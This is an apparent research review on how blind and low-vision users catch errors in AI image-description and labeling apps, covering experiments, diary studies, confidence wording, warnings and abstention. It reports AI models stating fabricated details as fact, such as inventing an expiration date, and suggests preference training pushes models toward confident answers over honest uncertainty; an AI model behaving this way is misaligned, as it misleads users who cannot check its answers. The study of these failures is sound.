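When participants are asked how confident they are is crucial. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a deepfake detection experiment, participants were more confident than accurate, but they stated their confidence only once per set of clips, after two rounds of judgments. The paper acknowledges that this can't show whether they were more confident when they were right, or whether feedback changed their confidence. Verbal scales cause a smaller problem, because it is unclear what percentage "very certain" stands for. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested 136 people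 on real and synthetic images, converted a seven-point confidence scale into probabilities, but any such conversion is partly a guess about what people meant.

Confidence in one's own judgment is also different from trust in the app. To measure trust, researchers would ask how likely each description is to be right. The man in the earlier example has an app that identifies 90 of his 100 cans correctly but always calls diet cola "cola". If he answers "90%" every time, his calibration error is zero, although his answers contain no information about which cans are wrong. Researchers therefore need a second measure, such as his average trust in correct descriptions minus his average trust in wrong ones. His score on this measure is also zero, which is a poor result because it means he trusts wrong descriptions as much as correct ones.

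"Unsure" answers complicate all these measures. He and colleagues excluded them. *Can You Trust What You See?* also excluded them from accuracy but reported them separately (5.4% of responses). Hong and Kacorri counted the seven in their study as very uncertain rejections. The choice can change the results substantially. If a participant hears ten wrong descriptions, rejects four, accepts three and is unsure about three, her detection rate is 57% if the unsure answers are excluded, 70% if they count as rejections and 40% if they count as misses.

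### What can distort the results

Asking people to look for errors makes them more alert. Hong and Kacorri asked participants after every label whether it was correct, Chen and colleagues told theirs to search for unreliable claims, and MacLeod and colleagues warned theirs that captions could be wrong. Detection rates from such studies are therefore probably too high for everyday use, where nobody prompts users to check. The low stakes of a study push detection rates down, however, because missing an error, such as a mislabeled drink, has no consequences for participants.

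A study can avoid alerting participants to errors by hiding its purpose. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), participants rated the quality of image descriptions without being told about the errors. Each erroneous description differed only slightly from a correct one, so researchers could trace a lower rating to a particular mistake. Researchers who hide a study's purpose from blind participants should give them the correct descriptions afterward, as MacLeod and colleagues offered to do.

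Volunteers are often unusually experienced, as in the diary study. Chen and colleagues also recruited people who had already used apps based on vision-language models. These users have had time to learn what the apps get wrong. Beginners might miss more errors, or they might be warier because they have no good experiences to rely on, but there is little evidence either way.

Differences in how much participants can see can be a bigger problem. Of Hong and Kacorri's participants, three were totally blind, five could perceive light and four were legally blind, a category that includes people with useful sight. One of the four judged labels partly by looking at the products. In a group this small, a few such people can change the result. If four participants each caught 90% of the errors by sight and the other eight each caught 30%, the average would be 50%, even though no participant caught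 close to half of the errors.

Some researchers test sighted people instead of blind people. He and colleagues recruited participants online and withheld the images from them. Blindfolding participants does much the same in studies with objects. Neither method gives sighted people years of practice with touch, screen readers and unreliable apps. In *Grating haptic perception through touchscreen*, visually impaired and sighted participants recognized patterns about equally accurately, but the false alarm rate was 1.7% for visually impaired participants and 31% for sighted ones. Testing sighted people is useful for finding out whether errors can be detected from the text alone, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many errors blind people catch.

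The ground truth usually comes from sighted people, who can be wrong or too strict. A study by He and colleagues found that scoring against the official answers to VizWiz questions marked some valid answers as errors. A participant who accepted one of those answers would seem to have missed an error. Users may also disagree with researchers about what counts as an error. One of Hong and Kacorri's interviewees knew that Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but didn't "consider it wrong enough to call it wrong".

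Finally, most studies contain very few errors per person. If someone who catches half of all errors encounters seven, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 7), or about 0.19. Nearly half of such people would catch two or fewer, or five or more, by chance, so a high score may just be luck. Averaging over 12 people helps, but there are still too few errors to learn much about any one kind. Reducing one person's standard error to 0.05 would take 100 errors. If the app is right 90% of the time, that person would have to judge 1,000 descriptions to encounter them.

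### A design for systematic errors

The practical solution is to plant the errors, using an app that plays prepared descriptions and is wrong whenever a product has one particular feature. For example, the app might give the wrong variety for every can with a ring pull. Participants can feel a ring pull, and the link is arbitrary enough that experienced users wouldn't already know it. A second group would hear the same number of errors, scattered at random. If the first group came to catch more errors than the second, the pattern must have helped.

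Participants might handle 160 products, 40 of them wrongly described. At 30 seconds each, this would take 80 minutes, probably in two sessions. At first, participants would only sort the products into boxes, and the researchers would not mention errors. If a diet cola is described as ordinary cola and a participant puts it in the box for ordinary cola, they have accepted the description. The researchers can record this without alerting participants to the errors. Later, participants would judge whether each description is correct and state their confidence as a percentage.

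Users would also need to learn the correct answer occasionally, perhaps by using a barcode scanner on every fourth product. Without these checks, a user who missed all the errors would have nothing to learn from. Varying the frequency of the checks would show how many known errors users need to recognize a pattern.

A fair comparison also requires the products themselves to be equally difficult. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), an experiment with sighted people, used almost the same images for two types of AI mistake, so that differences between the images could not explain differences in how people judged the mistakes. A study of groceries could similarly describe each product wrongly to some participants and correctly to others.

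At the end, the researchers would ask participants when the app tends to be wrong. They would then give them 20 new products, ten of which have the feature, and ask them to predict whether the app would get each one right before hearing its description. Someone who guessed would have a 2% chance of getting 15 or more correct. The new products should include cans without ring pulls, to identify participants who have learned the cruder rule that the app is "bad at cans". Both the question and the prediction task are necessary because some people may predict well without being able to say why, and others may state a sensible rule that they never apply.

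No study of blind users appears to have controlled the errors and tested whether users could predict them. Hong and Kacorri repeated the same products and compared the two rounds, but did neither. Some users believe they know the patterns. One of Hong and Kacorri's interviewees, who never verified her text-reading apps' output, said the errors "kind of have patterns if you know what it is", but the study did not test whether she could predict the next one.

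## How many errors do blind users catch when tested?

In Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment, the most direct test so far, 12 blind and low-vision participants identified an average of 49% of the wrong labels their app gave them. They could pick up and shake every product, had heard the names of all 15, and knew they were looking for errors.

Hong's 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition*, had already reported the experiment published in 2024. It took place in participants' homes because of COVID-19. The app, URCam, used an image classifier, an older kind of model that picks one label from a fixed list instead of writing a description. The researchers had trained it further on 3,375 photos of the same 15 products that nine blind people had taken for an earlier study.

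The classifier scored every product on its list for each new photo. If the top score was below 0.4, or the scores were too evenly spread, the app returned "Don't know" and the participant tried again, most often by turning the product to show another side. This happened in about eight of each person's 30 trials. When the app gave a label, it was right 76% of the time.

The "Don't know" rule withheld the classifier's least confident guesses, so participants mostly had to catch wrong labels that the classifier had scored fairly highly. Because the classifier could only choose from its list, every wrong label was the name of another product in the same delivery.

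### What the counts add up to

Hong and Kacorri report averages per person. Multiplying them by 12 gives totals for the group:

| Label the app gave | Participant accepted it | Participant rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 262 | 10 | 272 |
| Wrong | 44 | 38 | 82 |

The detection rate, H, is therefore 38 out of 82, or about 0.46, and the false alarm rate, F, is 10 out of 272, or about 0.04. Under signal detection theory, these rates give a d′ of about 1.7, which means participants were fairly good at telling wrong labels from correct ones, and a c of about 0.9, which means they leaned strongly toward accepting the labels they heard.

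These figures are illustrative, because they treat 12 people as one person who judged 354 labels. The pooled rate of 0.46 differs from the published average of 0.49 because the average weights participants equally, whether they encountered four errors or 13. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since the app gave 88 wrong labels but only 82 appear among the judgments. H would be 0.50 if participants caught the other six and 0.43 if they missed them. The dissertation gives a lower average for false alarms (0.5 per person, not 0.83), which would raise d′ to about 1.9.

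The terms may confuse readers who look up the numbers, because Hong's dissertation calls an accepted wrong label a "false negative", the reverse of the 2024 paper's usage.

Checking helped participants filter out some of the wrong labels. About 24% of all the labels were wrong, compared with about 14%, or one in seven, of the labels participants accepted.

Being more suspicious would not clearly have helped the users. Someone with the same d′ but no bias toward accepting or rejecting labels would have caught about 66 of the 82 errors instead of 38, but would also have rejected about 54 correct labels instead of 10, making about 70 mistakes overall instead of 54. Leaning toward acceptance is reasonable for snacks and soft drinks, but it is a bad policy for the woman whose husband is allergic to peaches, because missing one error there is far worse than taking a few unnecessary photos.

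Detection rates also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. If everyone had been equally good at catching errors and had met seven each, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 19 points. The rest must come from differences in skill, in remaining sight, and in which products the app got wrong. With only 12 people, the average is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 69%.

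### Easy errors and hard ones

Participants caught errors when the product in their hands did not behave like the product the app named. One man found it easy to tell that the app had confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth "is more liquid". Hong and Kacorri attribute the low overall detection rate to products that share a shape, texture and weight, such as the two colas.

Eleven of the 15 products were similar to at least one other in the set: two colas, two sparkling waters, two coffees, two dried herbs and three bags of chips. The researchers chose the set to include such similarities, which are also common in kitchen cupboards, but a different set would have given a different detection rate. Neither publication breaks the errors down by product. A rate of one half could mean that participants caught about half of every kind of error, or that they caught nearly all the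 broth errors and hardly any of the cola ones. The participants' explanations fit the second reading better.

The list of names also gave participants evidence of errors. When the app called two cans of LaCroix "apricot", they could tell from the list that one label was wrong, which they could not tell by touch, but they still did not know which can was apricot. Hong's dissertation acknowledges that in real use people may not know the possible names in advance.

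### Confident and wrong

Participants' confidence was little help in finding the errors they had missed. They were certain or very certain 84% of the time when they accepted a wrong label, compared with 90% when they accepted a correct one. If they had gone back to every accepted label they felt unsure about, they would have rechecked roughly 33 labels and found about seven of the 44 missed errors.

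Participants' confidence was more informative when they rejected a label. They were certain or very certain 76% of the time when they rejected a wrong label, but only 40% of the time when they rejected a correct one. As a result, about nine in ten of their confident rejections were right, compared with about six in ten of their hesitant ones. Perhaps people reject confidently when they can feel a mismatch and hesitantly when something only seems odd. They have no such signal when they accept a label. For example, if the app calls a can of diet cola "cola", the can feels just as they would expect.

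They also decided faster when they felt very certain, averaging just under four seconds, compared with around eight seconds for all other judgments.

Eight of the 12 participants disagreed afterward that identifying errors had been challenging, five mildly and three strongly, although the group had missed about half of the errors. Three participants strongly agreed. Two of them had noticed that the app gave inconsistent labels and could not tell which to believe, and the third had trouble remembering all the products.

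In half of the 20 person-app pairs from the interviews, the person said that errors were not hard to identify. People judge this by the errors they notice, so the ones they miss don't make the task seem harder. One woman said of Seeing AI, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Another learned from sighted people that her text reader had made mistakes she hadn't noticed.

### Why the second round did not help

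Participants went through all 15 products twice, in a new order the second time. They caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their time per judgment fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.2, and they became less certain, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

The app sometimes gave the same product a different label the second time, and one participant said that she then became unsure about trusting it. If she had known she was holding the same can, the changed label would have been good evidence that at least one of the two labels was wrong. But she could not tell apart two cans that feel identical, so the app might have changed its answer or she might have picked up the other can.

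A wrong label repeated for the same product would have been worse, because the repetition would have seemed to confirm it. The paper does not report how many errors recurred in this way.

The two rounds probably could not have shown learning, because the procedure never told participants whether they had judged a label correctly. Someone who accepted a wrong label in the first round had no reason to reject it in the second. Participants could learn only from the inconsistencies and their own growing familiarity with the products.

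In any case, there is too little data to tell whether people improved between rounds. Each person met fewer than four errors per round, and individual scores varied so much that the difference between rounds has a standard error of roughly 16 percentage points. A real improvement of 10 or even 20 points could easily have been missed. Practice without correction did not visibly help over 30 trials, but blind users may still be able to learn an app's weak points. Hong and Kacorri call for studies over several sessions.

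### Errors in privacy filters

An app can also make mistakes about what to hide. Photos sent to a description service may show a bank card or a pill bottle, so researchers have developed filters that blur or mask private objects before the photo is sent. A blind user then has to know whether the filter covered the right object.

Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Trying to Piece It Together*, asked what information would help blind users catch errors. They interviewed 26 blind people about two kinds of filter: a focus mode, which shows one object and hides everything else, and a background mode, which hides one object and shows everything else. They then held seven focus groups with 16 blind people, using fictional audio examples. The examples included short descriptions of an object's color, dimensions or distance, meant to help listeners tell whether the filter had picked the right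 object.

Most participants did not find details such as color, dimensions and distance useful. Color was the least popular, particularly among people born blind. Dimensions didn't identify an object, since different objects can have the same measurements, and distance depended on where the camera was. Participants wanted the app to name the object, read out any distinctive text or logo on it, and list other things nearby, so that they could compare the answer with what they knew about the room. Some suggested vibration or tones instead of more speech.

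The study's examples were fictional, so it gives no detection rate, but it helps explain why users might catch or miss an error. "White, ten centimeters tall" fits a pill bottle and a salt shaker equally well, so a listener learns almost nothing from it about which one the filter hid. She can check "a bottle with a pharmacy label, next to the kettle" because she knows where the kettle is. But even with the preferred cues, if the model that chose the wrong object also names it, the name may repeat the mistake.

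A working prototype in *Designing Accessible Obfuscation Support for Blind Individuals' Visual Privacy Management* (Zhang, Stangl and colleagues, 2024) shows how that can happen. Twelve blind participants edited photos that included staged private objects. One version of the tool used a model to outline the objects and another, BLIP2, to caption each one. ChatGPT then received only the caption, to check whether it mentioned anything in a private category such as credit cards. If BLIP2 captioned a pill bottle as a jar of spice, ChatGPT would have no information that the photo contained medicine, and the bottle would not appear in the list of things to hide.

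After hiding something, participants could explore the edited photo by touch and hear BLIP2's caption of each part. But BLIP2 tended to describe blurred areas inaccurately, so the captions were least reliable for the areas participants most needed to check. Zhang and colleagues found that participants learned the editing options quickly but had trouble judging the results, and wanted to be told clearly whether the private content was still visible. In a second version, the researchers wrote the captions themselves to show what a more accurate tool might be like. The study gives no count of the errors participants caught or missed with either version.

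### When the user already knows the right answer

The closest comparison with the grocery experiment is a study of dictation. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, Hong, Vaing and colleagues (2020) had 12 blind and 12 sighted people each dictate 30 short messages in reply to prompts, such as one about a sick housemate who might need something from the shops. A phone with a blank screen then read the recognized text back once, and participants reported any difference from what they had said.

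Blind participants correctly identified 42% of the errors and sighted participants 38%. The difference could easily be due to chance, so years of listening to screen readers gave the blind participants no clear advantage. Yet for 351 of their 360 short messages, the blind participants were certain or very certain that they had found every error.

This result is striking because participants knew what the message should say, having composed it themselves a few seconds earlier. Someone who dictated "I think" and hears "of think" has clear evidence of the error, whereas a man holding a diet cola may miss an error because he has no evidence of it.

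Some of the errors were inaudible or nearly so, such as "doctors" for "doctor's", but participants across both groups still identified only 45% of the errors that did *not* sound like the original words, compared with 37% of those that did. They noticed 27 of 46 dropped words but only 9 of 51 added ones. This suggests that blind users may also miss hallucinated details in image descriptions, although an invented button on a washing machine is far more conspicuous than a stray filler word in a text message.

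So people miss errors through lapses in attention and memory even when they have the evidence to catch them. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may also have relaxed because the recognizer got only about 4% of words wrong. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) likewise warns that infrequent errors can make users too trusting. If the same happens with image descriptions, detection rates will fall as models improve, but fewer errors would probably go undetected overall. An app that is wrong 24% of the time, with half its errors caught, leaves 12 undetected errors in 100 descriptions, while one that is wrong 5% of the time leaves fewer than four even if its users catch only a quarter.

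### From one label to a long description

URCam labeled an object in the participant's hand with a word or two, whereas Be My AI's answers can take a minute to hear and may describe a street or a photograph. Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to detect in descriptions like Be My AI's, and the dictation study gives some support for this.

After the short messages, its participants answered three open questions at greater length. The blind participants' texts averaged 56 words, up from 26, and the share of errors they identified fell from 42% to 25%. The sighted group's rate fell almost as far. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they had focused on the short messages, each person dictated only three long texts, and these always came last. The long texts also contained more errors, which gave participants more to remember.

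Memory probably accounts for part of the fall. Participants heard the whole text before they reported any errors. One remembered mistakes at the beginning and end of a message, but "anything in the middle was fuzzy". For an error to count as identified, participants also had to name the word that was wrong, not just sense that something was off.

A vague suspicion is more useful with some descriptions than others. A user who suspects an error in a recipe can have it read again, but hearing it again may not help much by itself. In an online test with 30 sighted people in Hong's dissertation, hearing a phrase twice took longer but did not significantly improve detection. In another test, with 52 people, a 150-millisecond pause between words reduced missed multi-word errors by a third.

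Users can notice errors in a long description when its details conflict, which can't happen with a single label. For example, "Rottweiler" aroused suspicion because the same description mentioned a guide dog. Chen and colleagues' participants, who heard long descriptions, were usually right when they flagged a factual claim as unreliable, but this doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

The figure of one half therefore applies when a user is holding a familiar product and a researcher asks whether a single claim about it is true. The rate could well be higher when a description conflicts with what the user can feel or already knows. It is probably much lower when the error is a plausible detail in the middle of a 160-word description of something out of reach, and nobody has asked the user to check. No study appears to have counted how many such errors blind users catch.

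## Does trust follow accuracy, and can wording or warnings correct it?

Blind users' trust seems to depend on the errors they discover, which may be only a small share of the errors a system makes. An early sign of this came from a 2017 study in which MacLeod and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with computer-generated captions, which were much cruder than today's. Six of the captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong.

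When a caption made no sense, participants tended to invent details to explain it, even though the researchers had warned them about errors. One man heard the tennis racquet caption on the tweet about gay rights in Italy and thought the tennis player might be gay. The woman who thought the image of Hillary Clinton showed a skateboarder imagined an older man on the skateboard, because the tweet mentioned the idea that our best days are behind us.

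Both captions began with a warning of low confidence. Participants noticed these warnings, but some just found them funny. One man thought they were the least useful thing he had heard, since everyone knows a computer can be wrong. He couldn't explain the racquet either, but he saw it as a reason to read the article. If the caption was wrong, he expected the object to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball, not two statues of David.

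So he accepted that captions could be wrong in general, but this did not help him much to judge the one in front of him. He also had no idea how wrong a caption could be.

### Wording that stresses the chance of error

In their online experiment, MacLeod and colleagues tested whether different wording would make people more skeptical. They randomly assigned the 100 participants to one of four wordings. Each caption began with a statement of confidence, given as a percentage or in words, that stressed the chance of being either right or wrong. For the racquet caption, which had a confidence score of 10%, some participants heard "There's a 10% chance that's" a person holding a tennis racquet, and others heard "There's a 90% chance I'm wrong". The rest heard either "I'm only sort of confident" or "I have absolutely no idea, but my best guess is".

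Percentages and words made no significant difference, but stressing the chance of error did:

| Average rating | Wording stressed being right | Wording stressed being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that clashed with the tweet (of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| How far clashing captions helped people understand the image (of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| How far matching captions helped people understand the image (of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

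MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that stresses error because it made people rely less on clashing captions, all of which were at least partly wrong. But the effects are small, and the researchers appear to have treated the 400 ratings of clashing captions as independent, although they came from only 100 people. This would make the differences look more certain than they are. The two versions that express confidence in words also differ in strength, not just direction, since "absolutely no idea" expresses much more doubt than "only sort of confident".

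The last row of the table is more worrying than the researchers suggest. They call it ideal that people relied more on matching captions when the wording stressed error, but two of the four matching captions, the swimming bear and the broccoli, were also wrong. The wording seems to have made people rely more on how well a caption fitted the tweet. That helps them catch an error that doesn't fit, such as a tennis racquet in a story about gay rights, but not a plausible one, such as a can of diet cola described as "cola". It could even make them trust plausible errors more.

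The confidence scores were informative only when they were low. All four captions with scores of 25% or less were wrong. Of the four with scores of 94% or more, two were right, one was the pasta with broccoli, and one described an alligator on a golf course as a horse, with 98% confidence. Some participants in the group whose wording was meant to stress error therefore heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before the horse caption. Participants hardly used the scores anyway. Their trust averaged 2.0 out of 3 for captions with high scores and 1.96 for those with low scores.

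### Did trust rise because the models improved?

People trust newer models more than the captioning software that came just before them. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which used a Microsoft captioning model, trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale. In their GPT-4o study, it averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, which the researchers convert linearly to 3.07 on the four-point scale.

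The gap is large enough that its direction is probably right, but its size means little. The five-point scale ran from "not at all trustworthy" through "slightly", "somewhat" and plain "trustworthy" to "extremely trustworthy", so four of the five options express some trust and the middle one is not neutral. The two studies also had different participants, and only the newer app could hold a conversation.

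*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), an earlier and smaller report by the same team, gives an average trust rating of 3.75 out of 5 over 48 surveys, almost the same as in the GPT-4o study. One participant "never fully trusted the app", partly because of a personal policy. That policy is a sensible precaution, but it applies equally to right and wrong answers.

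In the GPT-4o study, participants chose one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries (6%), although 22% of the AI's responses to their answerable follow-up questions contained something false. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an entry could include several questions or none, but the difference suggests that many errors never affected a rating.

The errors that did lower trust were mostly ones that participants discovered right away, as with the airplane seat number. One participant asked about a button on a car stereo and got the wrong location. The man with the moldy cheese gave a low rating after his friend saw the mold.

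Participants were least trusting at work, where 11.7% of entries got one of the two lowest ratings, and in transit, where 7% did. This is possibly because people in these settings often act on an answer at once and so find out if it is wrong. For example, a man setting up a printer in his home office objected when the app described built-in braille markings that the printer did not have.

Trust also varied by task. Participants gave low trust ratings more often to reading text, which had the most false answers, than to other tasks. But Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute these ratings to unpredictable refusals and to the app reading some labels in full while summarizing others. Participants could notice both problems without seeing the text, but they would not have noticed a wrong dose or cooking time.

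Good experiences can also make people stop looking for errors. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as the app's answers kept proving right. This is reasonable if the checks covered the kinds of things the app gets wrong. If she had checked 50 food packages and no medicine bottles, she would have had little reason to trust it to read a dose.

### How plausible wrong answers sound

Diary entries reflect both the quality of an answer and whatever the user found out later. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, removed the effect of later discoveries by asking people to rate answers they could not check. The questions and photos came from VizWiz, the collection of blind people's photos. The answers came from GPT-4V, from an early version of Google's Gemini, and from people experienced in describing images for blind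 readers.

Twenty blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people each ranked and rated 36 answers. Some sighted raters saw the photo and judged whether the answer was correct. The others judged how likely it was to be correct, and some of the blind raters had a short description of the photo.

Blind raters found the answers highly plausible, at 0.84 on a scale up to 1, whether they came from GPT-4V, Gemini or a person. Sighted raters who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from GPT-4V or a person. An automatic comparison with reference answers to all 600 questions in the collection also rated Gemini lower, with 46% of its answers right compared with 68% of GPT-4V's. This scoring agreed only moderately with human judgment, but the gap is wide. Huh and colleagues also found that blind raters considered incorrect answers more plausible than sighted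 raters did.

Interviews with the blind raters suggest why such different sources sounded equally plausible. The raters thought detailed answers were more likely to be correct, which favored GPT-4V and the human describers. They also thought answers that expressed uncertainty were less likely to be correct, which favored Gemini because it seldom did so. The two effects seem to have roughly canceled out.

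One question was about the expiration date on a package of non-dairy cheese. GPT-4V answered that the photo was too blurry to read the date, and the human describer wrote that no date was visible. Gemini made up a date, "06 05 2023", so a blind reader who trusts the most definite answer would be misled.

Hedging can therefore mislead someone who is choosing between apps, because an app that hedges may seem worse than one that presents guesses as fact, even when the hedging app is more accurate. Hedging is more useful for comparing answers from the same app, because a user can learn that answers containing "probably" are less reliable than plain statements.

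The table compares trust and accuracy across these studies. The figures are not on a common scale.

| Study | How often the system was wrong | Trust | How users could discover errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues, online experiment | 6 of 10 captions named something not in the picture | 3.9 of 5 | Only from the text of the tweet |
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, older diary study | 68% of descriptions fell short of what a person would write | 2.43 of 4 | By acting on the answer or asking someone |
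| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, GPT-4o | 8% of first descriptions and 22% of responses to answerable follow-up questions contained something false | 3.76 of 5 | By acting on the answer or asking someone |
| Huh and colleagues | 32% of GPT-4V's answers and 54% of Gemini's, by automatic scoring | 0.84 of 1 for both | From the answer itself, sometimes with a short description |

The people in the first row, who heard mostly wrong captions in 2017, trusted them about as much as people trusted GPT-4o in daily life. Trust rose with accuracy in the two diary studies, which were also the ones in which people could act on the answers. Discovering errors this way would explain the pattern, but four studies with different scales can't prove that it does.

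### Higher ratings and more harm

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed a much larger group about accuracy and harm. Hanuschock and Silverman analyzed the answers of 622 users of AI visual description. Of these users, 8% considered the descriptions extremely accurate, 57% mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 1% not at all accurate.

Of the 458 disabled users, 68% chose "mostly" or "extremely" accurate, compared with 59% of the 164 nondisabled users. That difference is only about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. The disabled group also included 168 sighted people with other disabilities, so the ratings do not isolate the views of BLV users.

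The difference in harm is much clearer. Of the 290 BLV users, 61 (21%) reported that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users, with or without other disabilities. One respondent used AI to read and fill in tax forms, and a person who checked the forms found errors that would have led to serious filing mistakes.

Hanuschock and Silverman offer two explanations for why BLV users report more harm than sighted users. BLV users may be unable to check a description by looking, and some use the tools for riskier things, such as financial and medical documents. A third possibility is that they use the tools more often. About half of the BLV users used AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. The survey asked whether a mistake had ever harmed respondents, not how often this happened per use, so BLV users could report more harm even if each description were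 no riskier for them.

The 21% is also likely to be an undercount, since it leaves out mistakes that nobody discovered.

A tool can get high ratings and still cause frequent harm. If nine in ten of its descriptions are right, users can fairly call it "mostly accurate", but someone who uses it every day will still hear dozens of wrong descriptions a year.

### When users blame their own photos

A discovered error should lower trust in the app, at least for similar tasks, but it may not if the user blames the photo. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, participants often blamed low-stakes errors on their own lighting or aim. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one said. The paper calls this a self-blame bias and argues that it protects the model from scrutiny. The study interviewed only six people, five of them women, but all 19 of Adnin and Das's participants also suspected the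 photo first.

Blind users who blame their own photo for a wrong product name are often partly right. Based on the figures in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, about 96% of GPT-4.1's failures to identify products came from photos with blur, bad framing or rotation. But a sighted person could identify the product in every one of those photos, so a better model could have done so too.

Users' habit of blaming themselves is more harmful when the errors are systematic. Suppose an app tells a blind man that his can is cola, and a friend tells him it is diet cola. He assumes he held the can badly, so he takes the next photo more carefully. When the app says "cola" again, he is more confident than before because he knows the photo was good. He also learns nothing about the app's errors. If he had blamed the app, he might have started to check his colas.

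*Beyond Being Accurate* draws on research into how blind people think AI works to make the related point that they sometimes treat it as more authoritative than it is. Users who see the app this way would probably suspect their photo first when a description seems wrong.

Participants in the six interviews adjusted their trust to the stakes. One would double-check a medicine but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. This is a sensible way to decide what to check, but it does not depend on where the app is accurate. It happens to work for medicine labels because models often get printed numbers wrong. It would not help her catch a wrong description of something she considered unimportant, such as a snack with an allergen in it.

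### What a warning can and cannot catch

An app could warn users about doubtful answers so that they don't have to judge each one by how plausible it sounds. Such warnings help only if the model's uncertainty is higher when its answers are wrong.

Suppose a man hears 100 descriptions, ten of them wrong. Six of the errors come from blurred photos, and the other four describe diet cola as "cola". The app warns him when the model's confidence is low. It warns him about five of the six blurred photos and nine of the 90 correct descriptions, but none of the cola errors, because the model's confidence in those is high. He checks the 14 descriptions with warnings and catches five errors.

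If he had instead checked 20 descriptions at random, he would have caught only two errors on average, but he would have had about a 60% chance of catching at least one of the colas. The warnings improve his overall detection rate but give him no chance of catching this systematic error. They may even make it more dangerous, if he takes the lack of a warning as a sign that a description is correct.

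The numbers are invented, but wrong descriptions can have high confidence scores. The description of an alligator as a horse had a score of 98%. In Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment, about a quarter of the labels were wrong even though the app withheld the guesses with the lowest confidence scores.

### Confidence in words or percentages

Today's conversational models make the problem harder in one respect. The percentages in the 2017 captions came from a score the software calculated for each caption. When a conversational model writes "I'm fairly sure", the phrase is generated like the rest of the text and may not correspond to any measurement.

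Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training makes such models less likely to express uncertainty. Developers commonly adjust a model according to which answers people prefer, and people tend to dislike answers that admit uncertainty, so the model may learn to give plausible answers rather than cautious ones. The diary study did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding by Huh and colleagues that readers trusted hedged answers less. If the people who rate answers during training react the same way, they will rate a model lower for hedging even when the hedging is justified.

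Some participants in the diary study asked for more hedging. One wanted the app to say that it was unsure and then describe what was "probably" the case from what it could see. Another wanted a best guess with a caveat instead of a refusal to answer.

The most useful caveats tell people how to check. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an app asked about ripe fruit should say it is moderately confident and advise the user to check the fruit's softness and smell. This is better than a percentage because softness and smell don't depend on the photo. The advice could also expose an error made with high confidence, if the app gave it every time and not only when the model's confidence was low.

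A tool can also base its warnings on disagreement between several descriptions, as Chen and colleagues did, so no single model has to estimate its own uncertainty.

### Abstention

The strongest warning a model can give is to abstain, or decline to answer, because the user then has no answer to believe. Huh and colleagues tested how well six models abstained on the 600 VizWiz questions. Most sighted crowdworkers had found 230 of these questions unanswerable. Without special instructions, GPT-4V abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini on only 14%.

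An instruction to abstain when the photo was inadequate raised Gemini's figure to 51%, but it also led to more needless refusals. The published rates imply that Gemini went from about 30 justified refusals and ten needless ones to nearly 120 justified and just over 60 needless. This is a good trade for someone reading a medicine label, since a needless refusal means taking another photo and a guess could do much more harm, but it may not be for someone sorting laundry.

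Even people disagree about which questions are unanswerable. The human describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowdworkers had given up on, and declined to answer 61 of the other 370. Some of the "needless" refusals may therefore have been reasonable.

All six of those models are now old, and newer ones differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 factual questions and measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the correct answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But in November it reported 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models are not always more cautious. Its late October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

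If two models each knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions, these rates would determine how many wrong answers a listener hears. The first model would guess wrong on 59% of the other 40, so the listener would hear about 84 answers, 24 of them wrong. The second would guess wrong on 4%, so the listener would hear about 62 answers, two of them wrong. More than a quarter of the first model's answers would be false, even though it would sound more helpful.

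The test covers facts, not images, so these rates do not show how often the same models guess at a blurred label. A model might answer "I don't know" when asked for a historical date and still make up an expiration date. Even on facts, the top-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got only 54 on the test's main index, which runs from −100 to 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

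A model that learned to abstain whenever it was unsure would still make confident errors. It would make fewer random errors from bad photos, so a larger share of its remaining errors would be systematic. Users would hear fewer wrong answers and therefore get even less practice in spotting them.

Refusals can also mislead when they depend mostly on how sensitive a text is rather than how readable it is, as in the GPT-4o diary study. A user who assumed that refusals depend on photo quality would retake a good picture of a letter after a refusal, and would believe a guess when the text is unreadable.

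### Photo-quality alerts

A photo-quality alert can be reliable even when a confidence score is not, because software can measure blur or darkness without identifying what the picture shows. People also learn from the alert what to change. Participants in the diary study wanted these alerts, such as a message that a receipt was upside down and that they should turn it while keeping the phone still.

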